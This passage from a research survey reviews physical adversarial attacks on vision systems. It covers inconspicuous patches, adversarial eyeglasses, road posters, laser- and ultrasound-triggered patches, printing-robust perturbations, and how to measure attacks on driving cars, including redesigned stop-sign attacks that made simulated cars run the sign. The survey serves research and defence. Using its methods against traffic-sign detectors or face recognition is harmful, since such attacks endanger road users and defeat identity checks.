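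A Gram matrix does not record where features appear. Suppose a network measures only rust and streaks, at four points on a metal surface. Rust scores 1, 1, 0, 0 and streaks score 1, 0, 0, 0. The Gram matrix multiplies the scores point by point and adds the results, which gives 2 for rust with itself, 1 for streaks with itself and 1 for rust with streaks. If the streaky patch of rust moves from the first point to the last, all three totals stay the same. The search can therefore rearrange the stains until the classifier makes a mistake, with little effect on the measured style.

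The content loss, L_c, compares the altered picture with the original in the network's deeper layers, so that a sign still looks like a sign. The designer can leave it out when the altered area has no particular content. L_m is a smoothness penalty much like the total variation described earlier.

AdvCam simulates rotation, resizing, colour shifts and different backgrounds to prepare patterns for printing. Expectation over transformation averages the attack loss over such conditions, while AdvCam's formula uses the loss under the worst one.

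On 2,000 test images, Duan and colleagues found that raising λ from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the success rate by up to 20%. Enlarging the altered area from 40 by 40 pixels to 120 by 120 increased the rate by up to 40%. The objective has no term for the size of this area, although a larger area may be easier to notice, so λ controls only part of the attack's visibility.

The style loss also doesn't account for where the object will stand. It gives the same score to a bark texture on a tree, where Duan and colleagues tried one, as to the same texture on a stop sign, so the attacker has to choose a style that suits the setting. In other examples, the researchers hid the pattern beside the object, such as in a price tag that made a classifier label a revolver as toilet tissue. They showed digital examples to 130 people, who judged them natural about as often as adversarial images with a perturbation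 budget of 16/255, but the study did not include the printed versions.

### Searching among realistic images

Sharif and colleagues concluded in their later study that they could not express mathematically what makes glasses inconspicuous. They had tried gradually adjusting solid colours and generating symmetrical or repetitive patterns, with limited success. Symmetry was the wrong criterion because real glasses are not always symmetrical.

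Sharif and colleagues turned to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from examples using two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, in this case patterns for eyeglass frames, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until the generator produces convincing patterns. They trained the generator to fool a face-recognition system as well as the discriminator. The discriminator served as the visibility loss, so they did not have to write one by hand.

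How well the loss works depends on the quality of the examples it is based on, and other training objectives can outweigh it. When the researchers trained a generator to make glasses that would work for many different people, it began to produce conspicuous patterns. They got better results by grouping people with similar faces and training a separate generator for each group.

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-NAT*, divide earlier natural-looking patches into three groups. Some start as random noise and are given a fixed style, such as that of a cartoon. Others stay close to an image the designer picked. The rest come from searching a generative model's outputs, but only within one subject, such as dogs. Yan and colleagues argue that each restriction excludes patterns that might fool a detector better.

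Their own method uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description. The search starts with the description "A high quality image of a dog". It then adjusts the numbers that represent the word "dog", so the patch can gradually change from a dog to a bird or another subject. It alternates this with adjusting the initial noise, which varies the image within that subject.

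The objective contains only an attack loss, so there is no λ to adjust. Naturalness comes from the diffusion model, which has learned to produce realistic images, and from a limit on how far the search can change the initial noise. Nothing directly checks that the finished patch looks ordinary, and a realistic picture of a bird may still look out of place on a commuter's coat. Yan and colleagues asked 45 people to pick the most natural-looking patches from a set, which compares patches with one another and not with ordinary clothes.

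### Letting the carrier do the hiding

A designer can also hide an attack in something people already ignore. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) criticises earlier light-based attacks for projecting artificial-looking patterns, and uses shadows instead. Its attack succeeded on 98.23% and 90.47% of images from two collections of traffic signs, and misled a moving camera more than 95% of the time in real-world tests. *RFLA* (2023) uses light reflected from the sun or a flashlight. It joins points on a circle to form a shape, then optimises the shape's colour and transparency.

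Such carriers reduce the need for a visibility loss, but they limit where and when an attack can work. *RFLA* reports that reflected light is less effective in fog and rain. A familiar carrier can also look strange in context. For example, a crisp shadow on a sign looks odd when nothing nearby could cast it.

What counts as familiar can also change. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) traces wearable attacks on face recognition back to Sharif and colleagues' glasses, and notes that attacks with printed face masks became practical because the COVID-19 pandemic made masks normal. The same mask would have drawn more attention in many places in 2019.

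### Glasses, billboards and road posters

The five definitions are easy to apply to a faint sticker or an infrared lamp. Some well-known attacks are harder to place.

Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames are visible, so their stealthiness depends on looking natural. The researchers did not test this on people in their first study, and they acknowledged that only a study with human participants could measure it properly. They also had to use larger, more conspicuous frames for one wearer, who was the only person with glasses in the photographs they had used to train one of the recognition systems. The standard frames, which covered about 6% of the face image, did not hide him from that system. Frames covering 10% hid him in 80% of photographs.

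Gilmer and colleagues question whether the frames would get an impostor through a staffed checkpoint. A guard may compare the visitor with the photograph that the system has matched, and the glasses don't make the two faces look alike. An attacker would do better with a high-quality disguise that fooled the guard too. The frames could therefore look natural to a passer-by and still fail, because the guard could notice that the face is wrong without ever suspecting the glasses.

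In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) altered a roadside advertisement to make a passing self-driving car steer wrongly. In real-world tests, they shifted the average steering angle by up to 19.17 degrees. They wanted the new sign to be visually indistinguishable from the original, so they trained a discriminator to tell the two apart and added its loss to λ times the attack loss.

If drivers are the only observers, this attack probably does not need to be imperceptible. Most drivers will not remember the original advertisement in detail, and a completely different advertisement could look just as ordinary. But the company that paid for the advertisement has the original artwork and a reason to notice changes. If the attacker is worried about the company, the sign has to be indistinguishable from the original rather than merely unsuspicious.

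Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, designed posters that lie flat on the road and make a car's detector report a vehicle that is not there. Earlier posters had bright, artificial patterns. The new method, AdvRoad, trains a GAN on more than 2,000 drone pictures of road surfaces and again adds an attack loss weighted by λ. A second stage keeps the generator fixed and adjusts its random input to suit a particular scene. In digital tests on six detectors, between 37% and 63% of attempts produced a false vehicle within two metres of the poster.

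The original in this case is bare road, so a poster that exactly matched the asphalt beneath it would be imperceptible. AdvRoad's discriminator tests only whether the poster resembles road surfaces in general. A poster could pass that test and still look like a dark, fresh rectangle on a faded grey street. It might go unnoticed by a driver glancing at it from ten metres away but be obvious to a pedestrian walking across it.

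AdvRoad also addresses automated defences. Its generator can make many different posters, whereas defenders could retrain a detector to ignore a single fixed design.

### Patches that wait for a trigger

An ordinary adversarial patch affects every passing car, any of which may carry software that detects the patch. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a patch that stays harmless until sound waves disturb the motion sensors a camera uses to stabilize its image. This blurs the image in a particular way, and the patch causes an error only in images with that blur. In outdoor driving tests, the triggered patch hid an object in up to 100% of 150 consecutive frames and created a false one in up to 86.4%.

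Zhu and colleagues distinguish visual stealthiness, meaning that the patch does not look suspicious to people, from functional stealthiness, meaning that it has no effect until triggered. Their objective treats the two separately:

minimise over p: E[ L_pos + λ · L_neg ] + α · L_TV + β · L_content

Here p is the patch. L_pos is low when the patch works with the trigger, and L_neg is low when the patch has no effect without the trigger, even if ordinary vibration blurs the picture. L_TV is the smoothness penalty, and L_content keeps the patch close to a meaningful image. Raising λ makes the patch more reliably dormant, while raising β makes it look more ordinary. A designer who set β to zero could end up with a garish patch that affected only the target car, leaving little for other cars' software to detect but still visible to every pedestrian.

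In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend stealth to the attacker and the equipment. They argue that TPatch is risky because the attacker has to bring an ultrasonic device 30 centimetres square to within seven metres of a moving car, where the driver may notice. Zhu and colleagues had also considered mounting the device on a following vehicle or at the roadside, so the attacker would not always have to approach on foot.

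*L-HAWK* triggers its patch with a small laser, which puts a coloured stripe across the camera's image. The patch causes an error only when the stripe is present. The average success rate was 91.9% at 50 metres, compared with 59% for TPatch at seven metres. The greater distance makes the attacker harder to spot from the car, though anyone watching the camera feed while the laser is on could see the stripe.

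## Whether more stealth means less effect

Researchers often assume that making a physical attack harder to notice also makes it less reliable. The argument for this has five steps:

1. An attack works only if the camera's sensor registers the change.
2. Printing, distance and changing light erase small changes.
3. A reliable attack therefore needs a large change.
4. People notice large changes.
5. A reliable attack is therefore easy to notice.

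The argument's starting point is hard to dispute, because a model that receives the same image gives the same output. But a sensor can register things people cannot see, such as a near-infrared pattern on a road sign. The rest of the argument depends on testable facts about printers, cameras and eyesight.

Recent papers agree that the goals conflict but give different reasons. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, call the trade-off "inherent" for patches on traffic signs, because effective patches usually cover the number or arrow, which is also where drivers look. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks*, say that a patch limited to the colours of its surroundings has fewer ways to fool a detector. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes that strong patches often have high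 contrast, which makes them look less plausible. These are reasons to expect difficulty with position, colour and contrast, but they do not establish that every reliable attack must be conspicuous.

### Small changes on paper

The classic evidence that small changes get lost comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in normal indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to a classifier. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this experiment and the adversarial eyeglasses started the discussion of physical attacks.

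"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compares three ways of making adversarial images. The fast method changes every pixel value once, up or down, by the maximum amount allowed. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one brightness level and recalculates the best direction after each. The least-likely class method takes the same small steps towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The two iterative methods produce finer perturbations than the fast method, even with the same limit on the change to each pixel.

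The researchers measured a "destruction rate". They took the images that the model classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when altered, and counted how many of the altered versions it classified correctly after they were printed and photographed.

| Budget | Fast | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8/255 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
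| 4/255 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2/255 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Smaller budgets generally led to more destruction, and so did subtler methods with the same budget. Each experiment began with only 102 randomly chosen images, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The least-likely-class method was the most effective on digital files but the least effective on photographed prints. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, the model correctly classified only 1.0% of that method's images when given the files, but 60.0% when given photographs of the prints. For the fast method, the figures were 36.3% and 36.4%.

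When the researchers selected only images that the model had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the basic iterative method's destruction rate at 16/255 rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. They suggest that iterative methods often reach high confidence through precise combinations of pixel values that photography does not preserve.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machines that read ballots, points out that Kurakin and colleagues did not consider dithering. A printer has only a few inks, so it dithers, imitating intermediate shades with patterns of dots. Changing a pixel by a few brightness levels may move some of those dots or none.

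But physical distortion weakens some small changes more than others. Suppose one perturbation adds 16 to one pixel, subtracts 16 from the next, and so on, while another adds 4 to every pixel. Blur that averages neighbouring pixels removes the first perturbation but not the second, although the second is only a quarter of the size.

Kurakin and colleagues also did not try to make their images survive printing. They described their results as a lower bound on what an attack could achieve if it took the camera into account. The experiment is good evidence that small changes designed for digital images often fail when printed, but the researchers did not test small changes designed to survive printing.

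### Designing for the photograph

Xu, Szyller and colleagues ran that test in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They followed Kurakin and colleagues' procedure but used real photographs to guide the search.

At each step, a typical attack needs the model's output and a gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel would affect that output. Software can calculate both for a digital image. If the image is printed and photographed, software can still get the output by running the model on the photograph. The gradient is harder to get because software cannot compute the derivatives of the distortions that the printer and camera introduce.

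The straight-through estimator is a way around this problem. It writes the photograph, d(x + δ), as the altered file plus a difference:

d(x + δ) = (x + δ) + C

In the forward pass, the model receives the real photograph, with all its distortion. In the backward pass, the software treats C as a constant, so it computes the gradient as if raising a pixel by one level in the file raised the same pixel by one level in the photograph. This is called an identity gradient.

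For example, if a pixel has a value of 120 in the file and 135 in the photograph, C is 15. If the gradient indicates that a darker pixel would increase the model's error, the software lowers the file value to 119, which should produce 134 in the next photograph. The camera may record 133 instead, but the pixel is still darker, as intended. The software then calculates a new C from the new photograph.

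The approximation works well here because the attacks use only the gradient's direction, not its size. But it depends on the pixels lining up. If the software crops the photograph slightly off-centre, it may adjust the wrong pixels. Xu and colleagues give this as one possible reason their attack remained weaker than a purely digital one.

They tested six photographs with a colour laser printer, a phone camera and one classifier. They used two attacks, the fast method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), which took 12 small steps and closely resembled the basic iterative method. The classifier recognised five of the six unaltered images, both as files and after being printed and photographed. The table shows how many altered images it still classified correctly after printing and photography.

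| Budget | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with the estimator | Ordinary PGD | PGD with the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

With a budget of 4/255, the classifier got three of the photographed images right after ordinary PGD and none after PGD with the estimator. On the digital files, it got none of the ordinary PGD images right and three of the others. Both versions had the same budget, so the limit on the size of the change cannot explain why ordinary PGD failed on the photographed prints. Ordinary PGD had optimised the digital file, but the model received a photograph of the print.

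The researchers then tested patches in CARLA, a driving simulator. They altered a painting displayed in 20 street scenes and used AP50 to measure how well a detector found vehicles and pedestrians. AP50 is high when a detector finds most objects and reports few false ones. The forward pass used the simulator's full image, including lighting and weather. For the backward pass, they replaced the identity gradient with a simple perspective calculation, because the painting appeared tilted and smaller.

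With the unaltered painting, AP50 was 43.29%. It fell to 33.20% with a budget of 2/255, 17.12% at 4/255 and 4.22% at 8/255. At 8/255, the detector missed 436 objects, up from 306, and reported 110 objects where there was only background, up from 15. A patch with no limit on its changes, designed without the estimator, reduced AP50 only to 38.73%, so even the 2/255 patch was more effective than an unlimited patch from a poorer search.

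The new method still had a trade-off between stealth and effect. Each larger budget made the patch more effective, and removing the limit brought AP50 down to 0%.

The physical evidence is also narrow. It covers six images, one printer and one phone camera, held in roughly the same position each time. Any wrong answer counted as a success. Xu and colleagues left combining their method with expectation over transformation to future work, so the printouts are weak evidence about other distances, angles or lighting. They also did not ask people whether they could see the changes.

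*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) presents PAPLA, which also puts real equipment into the search, using a projector to learn patches in the physical world. The paper says that physical attacks are currently designed digitally and then printed. If so, many apparent trade-offs between stealth and effect may partly come from differences between the simulation and the real equipment.

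### One view or many

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* gives a reason to be cautious about results from a single camera position. In simulation, the study compared a vehicle-roof decal that could use any pixel values with one that had to be smooth, use printable colours, contain no detail too fine for the camera, and stay fairly close to a reference design. With these restrictions, the attack success rate on one model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

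All four restrictions narrow the search, though only the last resembles a stealth requirement. The number of values the software could adjust fell from 196,608 to 378.

The researchers then designed a separate decal for each of 24 images. These decals succeeded every time, with or without the restrictions. On the same images, a single unrestricted decal designed for many vehicles and views succeeded in 58.3% of cases, and a restricted one in 41.7%. The restrictions seemed to reduce the success rate only when a decal had to work across many vehicles and views.

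The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers tested the single-image decals on the same images they had used to design them, so they call the results an upper bound rather than an attack. The two general-purpose decals also differed in other ways, including whether the design process simulated printing. The contrast still matters for Xu and colleagues' result, because their printouts had to work from only one approximate camera position. An imperceptible change may be strong enough to work from one view but too weak to work throughout the approach to a road sign.

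### Large changes that people miss

*IAP* argues that large changes can go unnoticed, so designers should place them where people are unlikely to see them instead of keeping every change small. Its method looks for an area that strongly affects the model and has enough texture to hide changes. It then makes pixels lighter or darker while keeping their base colour, and penalises changes more heavily in smooth areas, where people notice them more easily.

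In digital tests on ordinary photographs, patches covering 14% of the image made four models report a toaster in 99.1% to 99.6% of cases. The researchers also showed 28 people pairs of images, one clean and one altered. Participants picked out the altered image 94.5% of the time for a patch with a budget of 16/255, but only 4.2% of the time for *IAP*, which had no budget.

All the participants had a background in machine learning and could compare each image with the original, so this was a demanding test. The results cast doubt on the common assumption that people will not notice changes of up to 16/255. Xu and colleagues used a smaller limit for their main printout result, but they would need a similar test to show that their changes were imperceptible.

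Enlarging the patch from 2% to 14% of the image raised the success rate from 72.2% to 99.4% and made the patch less noticeable by the researchers' similarity measures. The larger area let the search spread the alteration out. But giving more weight to invisibility reduced the success rate slightly, and giving it too much weight worsened both the success rate and invisibility.

The physical test was less demanding on stealth. The researchers printed patches and photographed them with five kinds of object from different viewpoints, and the attack succeeded 70% of the time on average. Any wrong answer counted as a success, whereas the digital attack had to produce a particular label. The printed patches started from a picture of a sticker, while the digital ones started from the image underneath, so the 4.2% detection rate does not apply to the printed patches.

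A change can also be large and plainly visible without looking suspicious, like AdvCam's artificial stains on a stop sign. The size of a change matters much less when the goal is naturalness than when it is imperceptibility.

### Attempts to achieve both

RFCoA, the attack presented in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, is designed to use features that survive photography. It relies on robust features, which survive noise and matter to many models, as distinct from non-robust features, which help a model make predictions but vary between models and are easily disrupted by noise. Noise in a picture of a black swan, for instance, shifted a model's attention from the feathers to the neck, head and beak.

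RFCoA extracts robust features of the target label and blends them into the parts of the picture that the model relies on most. It then removes unnecessary alterations. People can see robust features too, so the method also adjusts how strongly the features appear.

The researchers printed 100 images, each 10 centimetres square, and photographed them from 10 centimetres away. On average, the attack produced the intended label in 83% of cases on the three models used to design it and in 44% on nine others. At 20 centimetres, the rates were 74% and 38%. At an angle of 45 degrees, the rate on the other models fell to 22%.

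Four competing attacks reached at most 46% on the design models and 19% on the others at 10 centimetres. Two of them used patches that changed the pictures more than RFCoA did, according to the similarity scores SSIM and LPIPS, yet were less effective. More visible changes did not make attacks more effective in this comparison, but the attacks also differed in many other ways. The researchers calculated the similarity scores from digital files, and a test at 20 centimetres is very different from a camera approaching a road sign.

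Liu and colleagues kept a restriction on colour and improved the search. They first designed a "teacher" patch that could use any colour, then a "student" patch limited to the main colours of its intended surroundings. They optimised the student both to fool a person detector directly and to produce internal responses in the detector like the teacher's. The technique borrows from knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another.

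In digital tests on pictures of pedestrians, the student patch reduced the detector's average precision to 21.46%. AdvCat, an earlier method that the researchers ran with colours from the same surroundings but no teacher, reduced it to 28.85%, and a plain grey patch left it at 68.46%. On three detectors not used in the design, the averages were 51.27% for the student and 62.23% for AdvCat. The student outperformed AdvCat without using more conspicuous colours, so at least some of AdvCat's weakness came from its search.

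The colour restriction still seemed to make the patch less effective, because the method brought the student closer to the teacher's performance but did not match it. In physical trials, Liu and colleagues found that their patch fooled the detector more effectively than competing patches did. They judged by eye how well it blended in.

Ji and colleagues addressed the problem of position by putting the patch around the edge of a traffic sign, leaving the number or symbol uncovered. The ring's width was 4% of the image's shorter side, and it covered less than 10% of the pixels on average. When designing the ring, they matched its colours and textures to the sign and simulated changes in angle, size and brightness.

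The researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The model used in the design misclassified 78.3% of them, and three other models misclassified between 43.3% and 51.7%. The attack succeeded less often at greater distances, although the researchers note that the small printouts lost image quality sooner than full-size signs would have.

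Moving the patch reduced one conflict between stealth and effect but left others. A wider ring fooled the model more often but covered more of the sign. The design also penalised colour differences between the ring and its surroundings only when they exceeded 12. According to the same paper, differences of 10 to 49 on that scale are "clearly noticeable". The researchers chose this threshold because a stricter one would have reduced the success rate. The attack leaves the sign readable, but a driver might well notice that its border is the wrong colour.

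### Limits in principle and limits of the search

Given these results, we need to distinguish what current methods can find from what any method could find. Let E(v) be the highest success rate that any pattern could achieve, under a fixed set of conditions, without exceeding a visibility of v. Raising v rules out no patterns, so E(v) cannot fall as v rises. In this limited sense, requiring stealth can never improve the best possible attack.

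More stealth may not reduce the effect, though. Suppose E(v) is 30% when v is 1 and 95% when v is 2 or higher. If people begin to notice the change when v is 3, an attacker can get the full 95% without being noticed. If they begin to notice it when v is 1.5, the attacker has to choose between stealth and the full effect. The trade-off therefore depends on whether E(v) levels off before people notice the change.

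A successful experiment gives a lower bound on E(v) because it proves that at least one suitable pattern exists, but a failure doesn't give an upper bound, since a better search might have succeeded. For example, the straight-through estimator found patterns that worked with a budget of 4/255, where ordinary PGD's failures had suggested a physical limit.

Camera resolution is one real physical limit. In the decal study, one camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of the scene, while the two-metre decal had 256 points along each side, so about seven points fell across the width of each pixel. If a pattern makes half the points within a pixel brighter by 8 and the other half darker by 8, the camera records no change, and no search can make that detail reach the model. The decal has 65,536 separately coloured points, but the camera can distinguish only about 1,300 areas.

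Distance makes this limit tighter. In the simple unit that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, many small changes add up to a large total. Doubling the distance to a sign reduces the number of pixels it covers to about a quarter, so each change would have to be about four times as large to produce the same total, such as 16/255 instead of 4/255. Real models are more complicated, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests why a pattern that must work from far away may need a larger change, which someone standing beside the sign would see.

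There is no similar calculation for naturalness. A van could carry any of thousands of ordinary-looking logos, and some might fool a detector as well as the best garish pattern. If a search doesn't find one, it may still exist among the logos that weren't tested.

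## How effectiveness is measured

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because a "success" can be anything from one wrong label on one photograph to a car driving through a stop sign. Simple tests are the most common because they are cheap and easy to repeat, but an attack can succeed in them without changing how the whole machine behaves.

### Success on single images

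The simplest measure is the attack success rate on single images. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark based on photographs of 14,651 real traffic signs, leaves out signs that the detector misses without any attack, much as Eykholt and colleagues did with camera positions:

attack success rate = (signs recognised without the patch but not with it) / (signs recognised without the patch)

Suppose a detector recognises 80 of 100 unaltered signs, and a patch makes it fail on 40 of those 80. The attack success rate is 50%. The detector now fails on 60 signs, but the patch caused only 40 of those failures.

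In *REAP*'s tests, three ordinary detectors missed 4.3%, 14.1% and 18.5% of signs without a patch. A ten-inch-square patch raised these rates to 15.4%, 32.0% and 33.7%. The patch added 15.2 percentage points to the third detector's miss rate, so attributing the full 33.7% to the patch would overstate its effect by more than a factor of two.

The result also depends on the confidence threshold. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and software discards the boxes that score below the threshold. If a patch lowers a stop sign's score from 0.9 to 0.55, the attack succeeds with a threshold of 0.6 and fails with a threshold of 0.5. Two studies that use different thresholds could therefore report opposite results for the same patch and detector.

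Unrealistic test images can also exaggerate a patch's effectiveness. A common shortcut is to paste a patch onto a standard drawing of a sign and put the sign on random backgrounds. When *REAP* did this with the ten-inch patch, one detector's miss rate rose from 19.8% to 76.9%. When it digitally added a patch of that size to photographs of real signs, matching each sign's angle and lighting, miss rates rose by only 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the detector.

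### Falls in detection accuracy

Many studies report how far a patch lowers a detector's average precision, to avoid relying on one confidence threshold. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision combines the precision at every level of recall into one number, and mean average precision averages that number over different kinds of object. In *REAP*, a ten-inch patch lowered one detector's mean average precision from 72.9% to 59.4%, and two patches of 10 by 20 inches lowered it to 18.2%.

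Average precision measures how well a detector performs on a whole set of objects, so it may not show how well an attack hid one of them. Suppose a detector finds all ten pedestrians in a photograph and makes no false detections. If one pedestrian puts on an adversarial T-shirt and the detector misses only that person, average precision falls just from 100% to 90%, even though the T-shirt hid its wearer completely. Average precision can also fall because of false detections, which don't help someone trying to hide.

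Researchers often use different measures for digital and physical tests. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) uses average precision for its digital tests and an attack success rate for photographs of two people wearing the printed clothes. An attack on a photograph succeeds if none of the detector's "person" boxes has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the correct box. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

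A box drawn exactly around the wearer's upper half would score 0.5, so the attack would count as a success even though the detector had found a person there. The change of measure also makes it hard to tell how much effectiveness the clothes lost when they were printed and photographed.

### Grids of distances and angles

A more demanding test is to photograph or film the same object from many positions and report the success rate for each. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports such a test of DiffSign, its method for making posters that a detector mistakes for traffic signs. The researchers filmed posters 60 centimetres square from up to 30 metres away, at several angles, in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The overall success rate was 83.3%, but the rate for the false stop sign fell from 85.4% in sunshine to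 47.8% at night.

Averages over distance can hide even larger differences. The table shows results for two detectors that were not used in designing DiffSign.

| Distance | False stop sign, YOLO v4 | False 5 km/h sign, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 53% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 93% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 44% | 94% |
| 20–25 m | 32% | 85% |
| 25–30 m | 17% | 70% |
| Average | 64% | 84% |

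The first attack weakens steadily with distance, while the second is at its weakest close up. Whether this matters depends on when the car has to act. A false stop sign that appears only in the last ten metres may come too late to stop a fast car.

Distances are also hard to compare when the objects differ in size. Ji and colleagues photographed A4 printouts from up to 1.5 metres. At that distance, a sign as wide as an A4 sheet appears the same size in a photo as a 75-centimetre sign seen from about 5.4 metres. Their photographs therefore represent only the last few metres of a car's approach to a full-size sign.

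### Videos and drives

A video captures motion blur and the changes in view as a camera approaches, but studies usually report only the share of frames in which the attack succeeds. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that this figure can't be used to compare patches fairly, because it is difficult to control all the conditions that affect the result. The paper instead displays patches on screens in a fixed arrangement, so that they are easy to swap. However, screens give off their own light, so the results may not apply to printed patches.

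The share of frames in which an attack succeeds also does not reflect the order of those frames. Many systems follow objects with a tracker, which links detections across frames and keeps an object in memory if the detector briefly loses it. A tracker might drop an object only after 40 missed frames in a row. If an attack succeeds in 90% of frames, independently in each, it has only about a 1.5% chance of succeeding in any given run of 40.

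Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that attacks aimed only at the detector needed a success rate above 98% to affect tracking. Their own attack, aimed at the tracker, succeeded nearly 100% of the time after altering an average of three frames, while attacks aimed at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. A frame-by-frame success rate can therefore make an attack on the detector look much stronger than it is, because the attack can succeed in most frames without affecting tracking. It can also make an attack on the tracker look much weaker than it is, because three frames are a tiny share of any video.

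*ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that reason before they act, measures how far a simulated car strays from its reference path under attack and subtracts how far it strays without one. If the car drifts by 0.8 metres under attack and 0.3 metres without it, the excess is 0.5 metres. The attack counts as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold for a minimum number of consecutive steps. This rule excludes a single twitch but can still count a serious swerve late in the drive, which averaging over the whole drive would dilute.

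### Effects on the whole machine

System-level tests measure what the machine does. *AD²* (2026), which tests attacks on simulated cars, reports a driving score along with its two components. The score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that falls as the car commits infractions. A car that completes 80% of its route with a factor of 0.6 scores 48, and so does a car that commits no infractions but stops for good after 48% of the route. The components are therefore needed to tell whether an attack made the car drive dangerously or only made it stop.

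Complete systems also fail without an attack. In tests on one recorded drive, *Off the Rails* (2026) found that one driving planner's collision rate was 16.7% without an adversarial patch and 33.3% with it, while another's rose from 8.3% to 25.0%.

An attack's measured success rate can include many failures that the attack did not cause. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests patches on models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. A simulated patch, designed without access to the target model, had a success rate of 86.0%. With no patch, the robot's ordinary failures would have counted as a 23.5% success rate, and a harmless patch scored 39.5%. More than a third of the failures with the adversarial patch might therefore have happened with any unfamiliar object in view.

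*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) compares a real robot's performance with and without an adversarial patch, using 50 trials in each condition. The patch reduced the robot's success at putting a bottle into a pot from 72% to 12%, and at moving a toy tiger between bowls from 58% to 8%. However, *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) points out that overall failure does not show whether a patch disrupted the robot's handling of one chosen object or its behavior in general.

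### Stop signs in a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues asked whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They tested Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method, RP2, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and ran detectors on the video. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign and randomly removed its detections to match the rate of missed detections they had measured at each distance.

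The attacks hid the sign from the detectors about 45% of the time on average. None of them made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph.

Timing was the main reason. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one detector still found the SIB version in 90.4% of frames, so the car was already tracking the sign before it had to brake.

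The detector-level figures also overstated the attacks' effectiveness. The highest, 71.2% for RP2, was an average over nine distance ranges. In the five farthest ranges, beyond 20 metres, the target detector could not find an unaltered stop sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The formula in *REAP* would have excluded most of the successes counted for RP2.

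Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed two things about how the attacks are designed to work at different distances. Earlier designers had used expectation over transformation with every apparent size of the sign equally likely. But when a car approaches a sign at constant speed, the sign spends more time at small apparent sizes than at large ones. If a sign is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres, it is 60 pixels wide at 20 metres and 120 at 10 metres, so the car spends twice as long in the range from 30 to 60 pixels as in the range from 60 to 120. In general, the probability density of a size s is proportional to 1/s², and the new design sampled sizes from this distribution.

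The second change limited the design process to distances that could affect the outcome, from the point where the detector first finds an ordinary sign to the point where the car must start braking. After that point, the car would cross the line even if it recognised the sign.

With both changes, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average, up from none. The first change alone raised the rate to about 20%, and the second alone to about 28%. Results still varied with speed. One version of FTE succeeded in every run at 35 mph but in only 10% at 25 mph, even with an extra smoothness penalty.

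The finding that earlier attacks had no effect does not hold for all settings or all attacks. With other settings for the tracker and brakes, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, compared with 98% for the redesigned version. An earlier adversarial T-shirt, meant to hide pedestrians, caused simulated collisions in about 47% of runs before any redesign. The simulation may also have underestimated the original attacks, because it removed detections independently of one another. Real detectors tend to miss an object several frames in a row, which makes the tracker more likely to drop it.

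### Commercial cars that remember signs

Commercial cars are harder to attack because attackers cannot inspect their software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs using the same three attacks, each designed on two publicly available detectors. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised only one each, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

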